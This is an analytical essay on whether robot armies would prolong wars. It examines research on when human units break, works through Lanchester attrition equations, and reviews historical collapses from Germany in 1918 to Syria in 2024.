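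His evidence about soldiers can also support either side. He cites interviews with 400 American soldiers from the Second World War, published by S. L. A. Marshall, in which only 15% had fired at enemy positions during an engagement, although 80% had the chance. Historians have since questioned Marshall's figures. If they are even roughly right, many soldiers already hold fire, and replacing them with machines that shoot when ordered to would make battles deadlier.

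### The people behind the machines

Strachan stresses that the people, the army and the government may each be ready to stop fighting at a different time, and robots replace only part of the army. The robots' pilots and mechanics can still lose heart, and so can the population that pays for them and the government that sends them. Gartzke grants that a society that loses its industries, infrastructure and information systems will suffer badly even if nobody dies.

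The Allied blockade of Germany in the First World War shows how pressure might bypass an army that does not break. German soldiers got food first, so the blockade had little effect on operations at the front, while civilians went hungry. After 1918 many Germans, and British writers such as Basil Liddell Hart, argued that the blockade had caused the revolution of November 1918 and that the revolution had caused the defeat. Historians still dispute both claims. In the Second World War the Allies hoped that bombing would turn Germans against Hitler, but it did not.

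People behind the lines can therefore break, but an enemy cannot count on it. Trying to break them also means starving or bombing them. Even if this ended a machine war as quickly as a human one, the war could be as harsh as the pessimists expect, with civilians suffering in place of soldiers.

### What would have to be true

For machine forces to make wars longer and harsher:

- Human units must often stop out of fear while they could still fight, and this must help to end wars. Alternatively, as Gartzke argues, losing machines must hurt governments too little to make them settle.
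- Governments must be slow to recall machines that are still able to fight.
- Sides that cannot win by destroying machines must turn on people instead.

For wars to end as before, or sooner:

- Exhaustion must have ended past wars more often than the collapse of armies did.
- Losing machines, money and industry must wear a country down about as fast as losing soldiers does.
- For an earlier end, governments must also be able to judge each other's stocks and production well enough to see who is running out, or be readier to stop because they can control their forces.
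- Commanders must be able to stop their machines, and must choose to make them hold fire when in doubt.

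## How human units break, and what combat equations show when one side does not

The pessimists' argument starts from the claim that soldiers usually stop fighting while they could still go on. Since the 1950s, analysts have looked for a regular level of losses, such as 30 percent, at which units stop, but they have not found one. If there were such a limit, it would be easy to work out what robots would change by removing it and letting the battle run on. Analysts have learned more about why units stop, which matters at least as much for robots.

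### The search for a casualty threshold

Dorothy Clark's 1954 study tested a rule already in use, that a unit is no longer effective once it has lost between 20 and 30 percent of its strength. According to Fain and colleagues, she used the records of 44 American infantry battalions in seven engagements in Europe during the Second World War to work out how much each had lost by the time it broke. Battalions whose attack stalled and later resumed had lost between 0 and 55 percent, those that switched from attack to defence between 6 and 99 percent, and those that withdrew from a defensive position between 11 and 73 percent. In 15 of her 43 cases, according to the Dupuy Institute, the battalion had lost more than 40 percent before it broke.

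Averages do not show this spread. Clark put the average loss among enlisted men at 26 percent for attackers who could not continue and 52 percent for defenders who withdrew to avoid a collapse. A commander who knew only that his battalion had lost 30 percent could not have used her data to tell whether it was about to break.

Even the percentage of losses is ambiguous, because battalions receive replacements. Attacking battalions that went over to the defence after 13 to 22 days had lost 28 percent of their enlisted men in total, but replacements had left them only 9 percent short. Clark also tried dividing losses by the number of days in action, which "produced a wide spread of data and no illumination". Her small sample covered only American infantry battalions, so it is weak evidence about larger units or other armies, but it is enough to rule out a single casualty threshold for the battalions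 she studied.

Helmbold tested a more flexible version of the rule in 1971. He let each side have its own breakpoint, picked at random from a range, so that one army might give up at 8 percent losses and another at 35. He assumed that the same range applied to every battle, and that the two sides' losses rose together in a fixed relation, so that the defender's losses could be calculated from the attacker's.

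Under these assumptions, if defenders generally lose twice as large a share of their force as attackers do, they should do so whether they win or lose, because the winner is the side that has not yet reached its breakpoint. Helmbold tested this on 1,080 battles from Gaston Bodart's *Kriegs-Lexicon*, a reference work on wars between 1618 and 1905. He found that the loser had lost about twice as large a share as the winner, whichever of them had attacked. No fixed relation between attackers' and defenders' losses can produce this pattern, and he called the hypothesis untenable.

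He also separated battles in which both armies could retreat from sieges, stormings and other fights in which one side was more or less trapped:

| Type of battle | Battles | Winner's average loss | Loser's average loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| Both sides could withdraw | 933 | 7.7% | 15.8% |
| One side could not easily withdraw | 147 | 14.0% | 28.6% |

In sieges, where one side could not easily leave, both sides lost nearly twice as much as in open battles. This gives a rough idea of what happens when a force stays in place longer, though sieges also differ from open battles in other ways.

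Helmbold tried to save the hypothesis by letting the relation between the two sides' losses depend on who had won. The fit improved, but an analyst would need to know the winner before running the model, so it could not be used to predict the winner. The losses also varied too much from battle to battle. In open battles, the winner's losses accounted for only about 7 percent of the variation in the loser's.

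Wainstein (1986), in *The Relationship of Battle Damage to Unit Combat Performance*, examined whether units that had suffered badly stopped, using 54 actions from the First World War to the Falklands War of 1982. The formations ranged from battalions to whole armies. In 43 of the actions, the formation went on attacking or defending despite losses he describes as heavy to appalling. In the other 11, it collapsed, surrendered, stalled, was repulsed or had to leave the line, after losing between virtually nothing and 56 percent. The unit that lost 56 percent was still advancing when another relieved it.

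Wainstein used actions for which he could find figures, and historians tend to write about units that fought on against the odds, so the 43 to 11 split should not be read as a rate. His cases do show that some units keep fighting after heavy losses and that others give up after hardly any. He accepted that losses affect the willingness to fight, but thought the relationship could not be defined precisely.

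### Why the 30 percent rule survives

Clark concluded in 1954 that the rule was a gross oversimplification, but it stayed in use. Christopher Lawrence, who runs the Dupuy Institute, describes its later use in a 1960s US Army manual on controlling field exercises. The manual printed curves giving the chance that a battalion would break at each level of losses. A defender was almost certain to break at around 40 percent casualties, and an attacker was almost certain to halt at around 20 percent. Lawrence writes that nobody knows where these figures came from and that he has lost hope of finding out.

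Clark guessed that the rule may have started as an average. Her attacking battalions' average losses were between 20 and 30 percent, so someone may once have calculated a similar figure and passed it on without saying how widely losses varied.

The rule is also convenient, because a wargame or computer simulation has to end its battles somehow and already keeps a running total of losses. It usually has no figure for morale, or for whether a company commander has noticed tanks behind him. Helmbold observed that some analysts had grave doubts about casualty thresholds but used them for lack of anything better. Commanders and armies disagreed on the number. Wainstein found 25, 30 and 33 percent in common use, and an American officer's estimate that the Soviet army would expect a battalion to lose 70 percent before relieving it.

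Modellers then applied the battalion figures to much larger formations. The figures are less plausible at that scale because most of a division's soldiers are not in the rifle companies, which take most of the losses. Lawrence notes that of the 91 American divisions that fought in the Second World War, only two lost more than 30 percent of their soldiers in a week. Many others had to halt or withdraw at far lower losses. One of the two, the 106th Infantry Division, kept fighting for days after losing more than 40 percent.

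### What makes units stop

Robert McQuie, an analyst at the US Army's Concepts Analysis Agency, asked in 1987 what had led forces to abandon an attack or a defence. The Dupuy Institute's *Battle Outcomes* (2017) reproduces his results. He had data on 80 engagements between 1941 and 1982, and used 52 of them to rank the reasons:

| Reason for giving up an attack or defence | Share of engagements |
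|---|---|
| Enemy outflanked, surrounded or broke through the force | 33% |
| Neighbouring friendly unit withdrew | 13% |
| No reserves left | 12% |
| Losses of men or equipment | 10% |
| Enemy achieved surprise | 8% |
| Enemy took key terrain | 6% |
| Truce or surrender | 6% |
| Enemy received reinforcements | 4% |
| Heavy shelling or air attack, supply shortage, weather, or orders to withdraw (2% each) | 8% |

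McQuie grouped the enemy's movements, including the withdrawal of a neighbouring unit, under manoeuvre, which accounted for 64 percent, while losses accounted for 10 percent. In most of his battles a force quit after losing less than a tenth of its strength, whereas many simulations stopped the fight at losses of 15 to 30 percent a day. Fain and colleagues report that his median attacker gave up after losing less than 4 percent, and his median defender after losing less than 8 percent.

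The reasons in the table count against Salinas's argument, although these low figures seem to support it. Units that stop with more than nine-tenths of their soldiers unhurt would seem able to do much more than they do. But a battalion that withdraws because the enemy is about to cut its supply road may be making a sound decision, and a commander of robots would have the same reason to pull them out.

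McQuie's list has no entry for fear or panic, so it cannot show how often they mattered. A researcher who reads in the records that a regiment fell back after being outflanked will put the case under manoeuvre, whether the colonel ordered the withdrawal or frightened soldiers started to run.

In 1988, Fain and colleagues studied 83 Second World War engagements in which one side was forced to change posture, meaning it had to give up its attack or its position. Divisions fought 62 of these engagements and regiments fought 21. The researchers also talked with 36 American veterans of such battles, some from Korea, about what had forced the change.

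Members of the groups blamed a flanking or enveloping move in six of the eight operations for which the discussions produced key factors, although the interviewers' guide had no question about enemy manoeuvre. A typical explanation was "They cut us off." Veterans of the defence of St Vith, in Belgium in December 1944, mentioned poor winter clothing, badly trained replacements and weak leadership, but agreed that none of these had caused the withdrawal. Their force left because the Germans would otherwise have surrounded it. One group added that five days of intense combat had exhausted everyone and begun to affect decisions, although the units could have held on longer.

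Exhaustion is one of the human weaknesses that Salinas expects robots to remove. At St Vith, exhaustion made the troops glad of the order to leave more than it caused them to leave. Veterans of the 106th Division, which collapsed nearby, blamed poor communications, little ammunition, no combat experience and a high turnover of men. Robots would not be inexperienced in the same way, but like any force they would suffer from lost communications and ammunition shortages.

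This evidence has several limits. Veterans may prefer to remember that they were outflanked rather than that they were afraid, and most of the 36 came from two operations. The researchers also left out engagements in which something outside the units involved had forced the change, and they chose only battles with American troops.

The study produced a set of if-then rules for simulations. The inputs included casualties, the attacker's advance relative to the width of the front, and the ratio of the two sides' numbers. The rules correctly identified the side forced to change posture in 74 to 95 percent of cases, depending on the version and the size of the unit. But the team had set the rules' numerical values using the same battles, so this was not an independent test. Lawrence calls the study inconclusive and says that nobody has followed it up. The finished model has no term for morale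 or leadership.

Trevor Dupuy, a retired colonel on the study team, had earlier suggested a rule in which losses were only one of four conditions. A defender would give way when any three were met: it had less than half the attacker's combat power, its loss rate exceeded a critical level, the attacker was advancing more than a kilometre a day, and enemy forces in the neighbouring sector had got 10 kilometres behind it. The critical loss rate was 6 percent for a division, 15 percent for a brigade and 42 percent for a battalion. He offered these as reasonable interim values until someone could analyse a large number of cases.

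Other analysts have treated breaking as a decision. *Analysis of unit breakpoints in land combat* (Adkins, 1975) models an infantry company commander who watches the fight, forecasts how it will go, and withdraws when continuing no longer makes sense. Fain and colleagues object that this ignores cases in which troops give way without an order, though they describe such cases as rare. If such cases are rare, most units that break do so because their officers withdraw them, and would have obeyed an order to stay. An officer commanding robots could also withdraw them, but he might wait longer because he would have fewer lives to save.

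Wainstein's view gives the pessimists the most support. He lists five things whose loss can put a unit out of action: people, equipment, supplies, command and morale. He thinks morale matters most, because nothing else explains why badly depleted units so often go on fighting well. When morale fails, panic or resignation can lead to defeat after light losses. He adds that poor troops, such as the Argentines in the Falklands, may also become ineffective early because they were never very effective. His view can be reconciled with McQuie's, because McQuie asked what event made a force stop, while Wainstein asked why units in similar trouble reacted so differently. An encirclement can be the event, for example, and morale then decides whether the unit surrenders, breaks out or holds.

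Wainstein's remarks about tanks come closest to the case of robots. A tank can keep fighting alone after its division has fallen apart, until the enemy destroys it, it breaks down or it runs out of fuel. Wainstein thinks losses damage the morale of tank crews less directly than that of infantry, because crews sit behind armour and see less of what happens to their comrades. He found that remnants of German armoured divisions attacked and defended with surprising success. But a tank division has few other fighters and little striking power once its tanks are gone, whereas an infantry division can put cooks and clerks into the line. A robot force whose remaining staff were pilots and mechanics would also have little striking power once it lost its robots.

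These studies make it likely that breaking protects many units from destruction, since most stop fighting while their losses are still modest. Their evidence that fear is the usual cause is much weaker. A robot force would probably fight on in some situations where soldiers would leave, but most of the common reasons for leaving would still apply to it.

### The square law

To estimate how much difference it would make if a force never broke, analysts use attrition models. The best known is the square law, which the English engineer Frederick Lanchester worked on around the time of the First World War. Taylor (1980) reports in *Lanchester-Type Models of Warfare* that the US military used models of this type to simulate combat ranging from platoon fights to theatre-wide campaigns.

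Lanchester's idea is that each side loses fighters at a rate proportional to the number of enemies shooting at it. Let $A$ and $B$ be the numbers still fighting on each side, and let every fighter destroy $k$ enemies an hour. Then

$$\frac{dA}{dt}=-kB,\qquad \frac{dB}{dt}=-kA.$$

At $k=0.05$, 20 fighters destroy one enemy an hour. If $A=1{,}000$ and $B=800$, the larger side destroys about 50 enemies in the first hour and loses about 40 fighters. The smaller side loses more fighters and had fewer to start with, so it becomes more outnumbered every hour.

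To find out where this leads, multiply the first equation by $A$ and the second by $B$. Both right-hand sides become $-kAB$, so $A^2$ and $B^2$ fall at exactly the same speed and the difference between them never changes:

$$A^2-B^2=1{,}000^2-800^2=360{,}000.$$

This is why analysts call it a square law. A side's fighting strength grows with the square of its numbers, so doubling its fighters quadruples its strength.

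Adding and subtracting the two equations gives the time. The sum $A+B$ shrinks by the factor $e^{-kt}$ after $t$ hours, while the difference $A-B$ grows by the factor $e^{kt}$. So the time to reach any given pair of strengths is

$$t=\frac{1}{k}\ln\frac{1{,}000+800}{A+B}.$$

If both sides break after losing 30 percent, the side that started with 800 breaks when 560 are left. At that moment $A^2=360{,}000+560^2=673{,}600$, so $A$ is about 821. The larger side has lost 179 of its 1,000, or 18 percent, which is short of its breaking point. The fight has lasted $20\ln(1{,}800/1{,}381)$, or about 5.3 hours, and the two sides have lost 419 between them.

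A rough calculation gives nearly the same result. The larger side averaged about 910 fighters over those 5.3 hours. At 0.05 kills an hour each, they would destroy about 241 enemies, compared with 240 by the exact method.

If neither side breaks, the fight goes on until $B=0$. Then $A^2=360{,}000$, so A has 600 of its 1,000 left. This takes $20\ln(1{,}800/600)$, or about 22 hours. A loses 400 and B loses all 800.

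If only the side of 1,000 can break, the side of 800 wins when 700 opponents remain. At that point $B^2=700^2-360{,}000=130{,}000$, so about 361 of the 800 are still fighting, and the side has lost 55 percent of its force. This takes $20\ln(1{,}800/1{,}061)$, or 10.6 hours.

| Who can break, at 30% losses | Winner | Hours | Lost by the 1,000 | Lost by the 800 | Total lost |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
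| Both sides | The 1,000 | 5.3 | 179 | 240 | 419 |
| Only the 800 | The 1,000 | 5.3 | 179 | 240 | 419 |
| Only the 1,000 | The 800 | 10.6 | 300 | 439 | 739 |
| Neither side | The 1,000 | 22.0 | 400 | 800 | 1,200 |

The effect of troops that do not break depends on which side has them. If the stronger side replaces its soldiers with robots of equal firepower, the battle does not change, because its soldiers would not have broken anyway. If the weaker side does so, it wins, the opposing soldiers suffer 300 losses instead of 179, and the battle takes twice as long. The battle lasts four times as long and destroys nearly three times as much only when neither side breaks, and most of the losses would then be machines.

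### How much an unbreakable force is worth

The same equation shows how small a force could be and still win by refusing to break. It has to have somebody left when the 1,000 are down to 700. In the limiting case the last of its fighters falls at that very moment, which gives

$$B_0^2=1{,}000^2-700^2=510{,}000,$$

so $B_0$ is about 714. A force of 715 would just do it, winning after about 17 hours with 35 fighters left. For comparison, if neither side could break, 715 fighters would need to be almost twice as deadly as their opponents to match 1,000 of them. In this model, never breaking is worth about as much as nearly doubling the rate at which each fighter kills.

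The result depends heavily on the breakpoint. If the 1,000 break at 50 percent losses, the unbreakable force needs about 866. If they break at 20 percent, it needs 600, and at 10 percent about 436. McQuie's forces mostly gave up at less than 10 percent, but usually because of where the enemy was, such as in a position to threaten their flanks. A machine force that sat still and refused to break would not create that threat, so these low breakpoints do not by themselves show that human armies would be very fragile against machines.

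A lower breakpoint also widens the gap between ordinary battles and fights to the finish. If both sides break at 10 percent, the first battle in the table ends after about 1.7 hours with 143 lost. In a fight to the finish, 1,200 are lost, more than eight times as many.

The form of the equation matters too. The square law assumes that each fighter aims at an enemy he can see and moves on to another once he has hit him. When fighters fire into an area without seeing individual targets, they hit more if more enemies are in it, so losses depend on the numbers on both sides:

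$$\frac{dA}{dt}=\frac{dB}{dt}=-cAB.$$

The two sides then lose fighters one for one. The 1,000 break after losing 300, so a little over 300 unbreakable opponents could beat them. An analyst who did not know which equation fitted a battle could misjudge the required force by a factor of more than two.

### What the equations leave out

McQuie thought Lanchester's equations were "a drastic misstatement of what drives the outcome of combat". They do not represent flanks, roads or hills, so they omit the reasons he found for almost two-thirds of the defeats he studied. Taylor, who wrote a two-volume treatise on such models, called checking them against history an important and elusive problem.

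*Continuous Flow Model of a Historical Battle* (Poggie, Matei and Kirchubel, 2022) puts some of this back in a simulation of Pickett's Charge, the failed Confederate attack at Gettysburg in 1863. It keeps Lanchester's rules for losses but adds slopes, fences, formations, morale and checks for retreat. The Confederates won only 6 percent of 1,000 slightly different runs. The terrain slowed the attackers and kept them under fire for longer, but the losses were lopsided mainly because the Confederates could not shoot effectively while walking. The plain square law assumes that everyone is always shooting. An earlier study used that law to model the same attack without terrain, and concluded that the Confederates could plausibly have taken the position with different tactics.

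The example also ignores reinforcement. In the first hour the 800 lose about 50. If 50 replacements arrived every hour, their number would hold steady while their opponents' number fell. Over a longer campaign, how quickly new machines arrive could matter more than whether the existing ones flee.

The smooth equations also leave out luck. Taylor notes that they describe the average course of a battle well unless few fighters are involved. *Discrete Lanchester Attrition Models* (Hankin, 2024) studies small fights in which ships sink one at a time and chance decides which goes next, though the larger fleet is more likely to sink an enemy ship. If nine ships meet eight equally good ones and both fleets fight to the last, the nine win about 66 percent of the time. If a fleet surrenders as soon as it is two ships behind, the nine win about 76 percent. The smaller fleet does better when neither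 side surrenders because it has more time to get lucky. This gives a small, outnumbered robot force a modest reason to keep fighting, even against opponents who will not break either.

The biggest omission from these equations is the commander's choice to withdraw. In the table's last row, the 800 robots keep fighting long after they have lost any realistic chance of winning. They lose 240 and destroy 179 in the first 5.3 hours, then lose the other 560 and destroy only 221. A commander using his robots well would withdraw them at some point and send them back when he had more. If he recalled them at 30 percent losses, the battle would look exactly like one between human forces.

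So the 1,200 is an upper limit, reached only if the weaker side's commander cannot stop his machines or has a reason to sacrifice them. He might sacrifice them to gain time, since a force that holds a bridge for 22 hours instead of 5 may allow the rest of the army to arrive. In December 1944 the strongpoints of the American 110th Infantry on the Our River delayed a German advance. Some held out for two days, and the regiment survived only as scattered remnants. Fain and colleagues credit the delay with giving the 101st Airborne Division time to reach Bastogne. Commanders sometimes ask soldiers to make this kind of sacrifice, and would presumably ask it of robots more often.

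### Losses in pursuit

In the equations, the killing also stops when one side breaks. In real battles, the worst killing often began then, because soldiers who turn their backs cannot defend themselves. Herodotus put the dead at Marathon in 490 BC at 6,400 Persians and 192 Athenians. According to Polybius, about 700 Romans and 8,000 Macedonians died at Cynoscephalae in 197 BC, and the Romans captured another 5,000. Ancient writers took their figures largely from the winners and did not separate those who died fighting from those who died running. Still, two lines of infantry facing each other were unlikely to produce losses of more than ten to one, so much of the killing probably came after one line gave way.

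The records of later battles may contain the same effect. Helmbold warned that reported casualties can include men killed after the break, since routs sometimes turn into massacres. This may partly explain why the losers in his data lost twice as large a share of their men as the winners, regardless of which side attacked. If so, some of the losses that look like a cause of breaking were a result of it.

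An orderly retreat can end the same way. In Korea in 1950, Chinese forces outflanked the US 2nd Infantry Division near Kunu-ri, and its commanders decided to withdraw. The road ran for six miles through a pass between ridges that the Chinese held. Under almost continuous fire, two regiments stopped functioning as fighting units, although the two sides had about equal numbers in the pass.

Pursuit therefore weakens the claim that breaking saves lives, but the worked example suggests that the claim still holds. Suppose the winners chased the 560 survivors and killed them all without loss. Total deaths would rise from 419 to 979, still 221 fewer than in the fight to the finish. The losing side would be wiped out in either case, so all 221 lives saved would be on the winning side, which would no longer be under fire once its opponents broke.

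Robots could change both retreat and pursuit. A retreating army could leave machines behind to hold the road until they were destroyed, whereas sensible soldiers in a rearguard would not fight to the last man if they could escape. Machines that did not panic could also withdraw in good order under fire, provided that the command reached them. Human pursuers get tired, outrun their supplies and stop for the night. Machines pursuing a broken human army may stop only when they run out of fuel or ammunition, or when somebody calls them back.

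## Have wars ended because armies broke?

When a battalion breaks, its side usually loses a position, and most broken battalions are fighting again within weeks. Breaking ends a war only if it spreads until the whole army can no longer fight, and the government stops the war as a result. Political scientists have measured how surrender spreads. The effect on governments is harder to isolate, because a country whose army is collapsing is usually also short of food, money or allies.

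### How surrender spreads through an army

In April 1865, near the end of the American Civil War, eight Confederate generals and 7,700 soldiers surrendered at Sailor's Creek in Virginia, after a string of similar surrenders. Robert E. Lee surrendered the rest of his army three days later. Lehmann and Zhukov (2017), in *Until the Bitter End?*, looked for this pattern in 597 battles from 82 conflicts between states from 1939 to 2011.

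They start from the problem facing a single soldier. If most of his comrades fight, his own effort helps, but if most of them give up, he runs the same risks for nothing. So he tries to guess what the others will do, and he bases the guess on what soldiers like him did in earlier battles. In simplified form, let $q$ be his estimate of the chance that enough comrades will fight, $b$ the value he places on helping a unit that holds together, $c$ the cost of fighting, and $p$ the cost of giving up, such as punishment or harsh captivity. Fighting is worth $qb-c$ to him and giving up is worth $-p$, so he fights when

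$$q\ge\frac{c-p}{b}.$$

Suppose $b=10$, $c=6$ and $p=1$. He then fights only if he thinks the chance is at least 50 percent. If news of surrenders elsewhere lowers his estimate from 55 to 45 percent, he gives up, and so does everyone who reasons as he does, although nothing about the enemy has changed. If the enemy treats prisoners so badly that $p=5$, he keeps fighting even if his estimate falls to 10 percent. The numbers are invented, but they show how an army can hold for years and then collapse in days.

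The data fit this account fairly well. When an army's recent surrenders were one standard deviation higher, surrenders in its next battle were 0.27 standard deviations higher on a logarithmic scale. Lehmann and Zhukov simulated an average summer battle for the Soviet army in the Second World War. With no recent surrenders, the model predicts about 69,000 prisoners. After 300,000 recent surrenders, roughly the Soviet figure for the Battle of Smolensk in 1941, it predicts about 297,000. Surrenders by other armies fighting the same enemy had a somewhat smaller effect.

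Soldiers were also more likely to surrender after their generals had done so. Where the enemy had not ratified the Geneva Conventions, which protect prisoners, past surrenders had no discernible effect. Earlier deaths and wounds did not predict surrender, so soldiers seem to have responded more to what their comrades did than to how dangerous the fighting had been.

Encirclement, rather than contagion, may explain some of this. In 1941 the Germans surrounded whole Soviet armies one after another, and men trapped near Kiev could surrender for the same reason as men trapped near Smolensk, without having heard that those men had surrendered. Lehmann and Zhukov tested whether past casualties explained the pattern, but had no measure of encirclement. Their best-fitting model also gave old battles almost as much weight as recent ones, which is a little odd if surrender spreads through news.

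If the study is broadly right, a robot force would remove this mechanism, because robots do not decide whether to fight by watching what other robots do. But the study only covers how collapse spreads from units to an army. The country it simulated lost about three million men in six months and did not make peace.

### Germany in 1918

Between mid-July 1918 and the armistice of 11 November, the Allies took about 385,000 German prisoners on the Western Front. That was roughly 100,000 a month, far more than at any earlier time in the war. Niall Ferguson treats these surrenders as decisive. He argues that the German army lost when its soldiers came to prefer captivity to fighting on, and that attrition had not beaten it, since for most of the war it had killed more of its enemies than it lost.

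Alexander Watson, a historian of morale in the German and British armies, treats exhaustion as the main cause. The German offensives of that spring had failed with enormous losses, and the survivors were outnumbered, hungry and often ill with influenza. In his account, they more often surrendered in groups, led by their junior officers, than mutinied or slipped away one by one. Those officers were as tired as their men and no longer expected to win.

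This disagreement matters for robot forces. If Watson is right, lieutenants and captains made many of the decisions that led the front to collapse. A robot force has few people at that level, so the decision to stop fighting would fall to generals or ministers, who are safer and better fed.

The high command did make such a decision on 29 September, when Hindenburg and Ludendorff, the army's leaders, told the Kaiser that Germany had to ask for an armistice at once. They had seen weeks of mass surrenders, but Bulgaria also left the war that day, and more than 200,000 American soldiers were landing in France every month. Strachan doubts that surrender on its own explains the outcome, and other defeats in the same war support him. Italy fought on after losing more than 250,000 men as prisoners at Caporetto in October 1917, as did Britain after 21 March 1918, when prisoners made up a very high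 share of its Fifth Army's losses.

Italy could fall back to a river line, and British and French divisions came to help, but Germany had no help coming in the autumn of 1918. The surrenders therefore probably affected when Germany lost more than whether it lost. Allied commanders were already preparing offensives for 1919, and these might well have been necessary against an army of machines that fought until it was destroyed.

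In late October 1918, German admirals planned one last attack on the British fleet. Their sailors refused to put to sea, which uncrewed ships would not have done, and the mutiny grew into the revolution that removed the Kaiser.

### Russia in 1917

Russia had already survived disasters that might have ended the war. In 1914, around the time of the Battle of Tannenberg, the Germans destroyed one of its armies and routed another. The following year, Russia lost vast territory and huge numbers of men in the Great Retreat. As Strachan points out, a "battle of annihilation" could destroy an army while the nation fought on.

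In March 1917 soldiers of the Petrograd garrison refused to keep firing on crowds protesting about bread and the war, and joined them. The tsar abdicated within days. The Provisional Government that replaced him kept fighting and ordered an offensive in July, which failed after a few days as units debated their orders, refused to attack or went home. The Bolsheviks, who had promised peace, took power in November and agreed an armistice in December.

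In February 1918 the Bolsheviks' negotiator, Leon Trotsky, announced that Russia would neither fight nor sign Germany's peace terms. The Germans advanced, met hardly any resistance, and made their terms harsher. On 3 March the Bolsheviks signed the Treaty of Brest-Litovsk, under which Russia gave up Poland, Ukraine, Finland and the Baltic provinces.

Russia in 1917 is the best case for the view that wars end when armies break, because it still had millions of men under arms, a great deal of land behind the front, and powerful allies. Its soldiers' unwillingness to fight brought down one government, helped to bring down a second, and left the third unable to refuse the enemy's terms.

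Robots would have mattered as much in the Petrograd garrison as at the front. A government with enough robots under its control might have cleared the streets in March and stayed in the war. It would still have had to feed the city, and railway and factory workers could still have gone on strike.

### Kabul and Damascus

The Taliban captured their first provincial capital of the 2021 offensive on 6 August and entered Kabul on 15 August. The Afghan government officially had about 300,000 soldiers and police, far more than the Taliban had, though many existed only on payrolls. Some units fought hard, but many others surrendered after little or no fighting, often because their commanders or local elders had arranged terms that let the men go home.

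The Syrian army collapsed almost as quickly. Rebels led by the Islamist group Hayat Tahrir al-Sham attacked from the north-west on 27 November 2024, took Aleppo within days, and reached Damascus on 8 December. Bashar al-Assad, whose government had survived more than 13 years of civil war, fled to Russia.

Both collapses look like the process that Lehmann and Zhukov describe, although their data cover only wars between states. When a city fell without a fight, the garrison of the next learned that others had stopped fighting. The offer of safe passage or amnesty also made giving up less dangerous.

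In both countries, however, the army broke after its foreign backers had left, turned elsewhere or been weakened. The United States had withdrawn almost all its troops from Afghanistan, along with the contractors who maintained Afghan aircraft. Russia was busy in Ukraine, and Israel had badly weakened Hezbollah, the Lebanese militia that had fought for Assad. Afghan soldiers who expected no help could reasonably accept terms.

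Robots might not have saved either government. Aircraft were the part of the Afghan forces that depended least on the courage of large numbers of men, but many stopped flying when the foreign mechanics left. A government that few people will fight for can use machines only as long as someone will supply and repair them.

### Governments that fought on

On 2 September 1870, Napoleon III surrendered to the Prussians at Sedan with around 100,000 men. Most of the rest of the regular French army was under siege in Metz and surrendered in October. By most definitions the French army had collapsed. But republicans in Paris had overthrown the empire two days after Sedan, and the new government refused to give up any territory. One of its ministers, Léon Gambetta, left the besieged capital by balloon and raised several hundred thousand new troops in the provinces.

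France held out for almost five more months, until Paris was starving and the Prussians had also beaten its new armies. It then accepted much the same terms it had refused in September. The defeat at Sedan did much to decide who would win, but it did not end the war.

The Soviet Union's losses in 1941 were far larger. It survived because it could replace soldiers faster than the Germans could capture them. It called up about five million reservists in the first weeks of the war and moved more than 1,500 factories east. Moscow lies about 1,000 kilometres from the 1941 frontier, and the German army was worn down and short of supplies by the time it neared the city. Britain, and later the United States, sent weapons and food. The state also punished soldiers who retreated, although coercion alone could not have produced new divisions.

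The table compares what each government still had when its army broke.

| Case | Fresh forces | Room to retreat | Allies | Enemy's terms | What happened |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| France, 1870 | Yes | Yes | None | Loss of Alsace and part of Lorraine | Fought on for five months and lost |
| Soviet Union, 1941 | Yes | Yes | Britain, then also the United States | None; Hitler meant to destroy the state | Fought on and won |
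| Russia, 1917–18 | Many men, few willing | Yes | Britain, France, United States | Loss of its western lands | Governments fell; a new one signed |
| Germany, 1918 | Very few | Some | Dropping out | President Wilson's peace programme, which looked bearable | Asked for an armistice |
| Afghanistan, 2021 | Few | Little | Had left | Safety for those who gave up | President fled |
| Syria, 2024 | Few | Little | Busy elsewhere | Amnesty for conscripts | President fled |

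Fresh forces seem to matter most. Both governments that fought on could raise new armies, while the others had too few men or men who would not serve. Room to retreat gives a government time to use its reserves, but Russia had plenty of room in 1917 and that did not help.

The enemy's terms also affect whether a defeated country makes peace. In 1866 a single battle, at Königgrätz, was enough for Austria to make peace with Prussia, although most of the Austrian army had escaped. Bismarck took no land from Austria for Prussia. Four years later he demanded French provinces, and France fought on after a far worse defeat. Hitler offered the Soviet Union nothing that any government could have accepted. His army also let around two million Soviet prisoners die by early 1942, which gave soldiers less reason to surrender.

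These are six famous cases, and they cannot show how often a broken army ends a war.

### Do battles predict when a war will end?

Ramsay (2008), in *Settling It on the Field*, asked why wars ended after one battle rather than an earlier one. He used US Army data on 379 battles from 15 twentieth-century wars, which he split into 35 pairs of opponents, such as France and Germany in 1940. Each pair stopped fighting once, so about 9 percent of the battles were a pair's last. He then estimated how the chance that a battle was the last changed with the losses, the balance of power and the amount of fighting so far. He let the data determine the shape of each relationship instead of assuming a straight line.

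If wars end because armies break, a sudden, lopsided defeat should make a war more likely to end. Ramsay measured how surprising each battle was by comparing each side's share of the losses in it with its share in the war up to then. The most surprising battles had about a 25 percent chance of being the last, and the least surprising about 8 percent, but with only 35 endings he could not rule out that the difference was due to chance. The effect was statistically significant in one of his alternative models and almost disappeared in others. Large differences between the two sides' losses over the whole war also had only a weak effect on whether it ended.

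He learned more from the amount of fighting. The chance that a war would end rose over the first 30 to 40 days of battle and then fell for a long time. After 250 to 300 days of battle, the sides were less likely to stop than they had been at the first battle. Towards the very end of the range, the chance rose steeply again.

Ramsay's explanation is that some governments go to war as a bluff and settle once they see that the enemy is serious. The remaining wars are between governments that are both serious, and those continue until one side is exhausted. If so, the early endings have little to do with armies breaking, since a bluffing government quits while its army can still fight. The late endings might involve broken armies, but the data do not show whether a side's army broke or its money ran out.

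His data leave out naval battles and mostly cover Western powers and Israel. Clark found that losses are a poor guide to whether a force has broken, so the weak result for surprising battles is only indirect evidence about collapse.

Weisiger's *Learning from the Battlefield* (2016) uses new data on when each country's battle deaths occurred in all the interstate wars in the Correlates of War database, a standard list of wars since 1816. Settlement became more likely as the fighting accumulated, and countries were more likely to make concessions after their battlefield results worsened. Short bursts of intense fighting did not bring settlement. Ramsay and Weisiger disagree about the long middle of a war, perhaps because Ramsay counted days of battle and Weisiger counted deaths. Neither study gives much support to the idea that one catastrophic battle makes a government settle.

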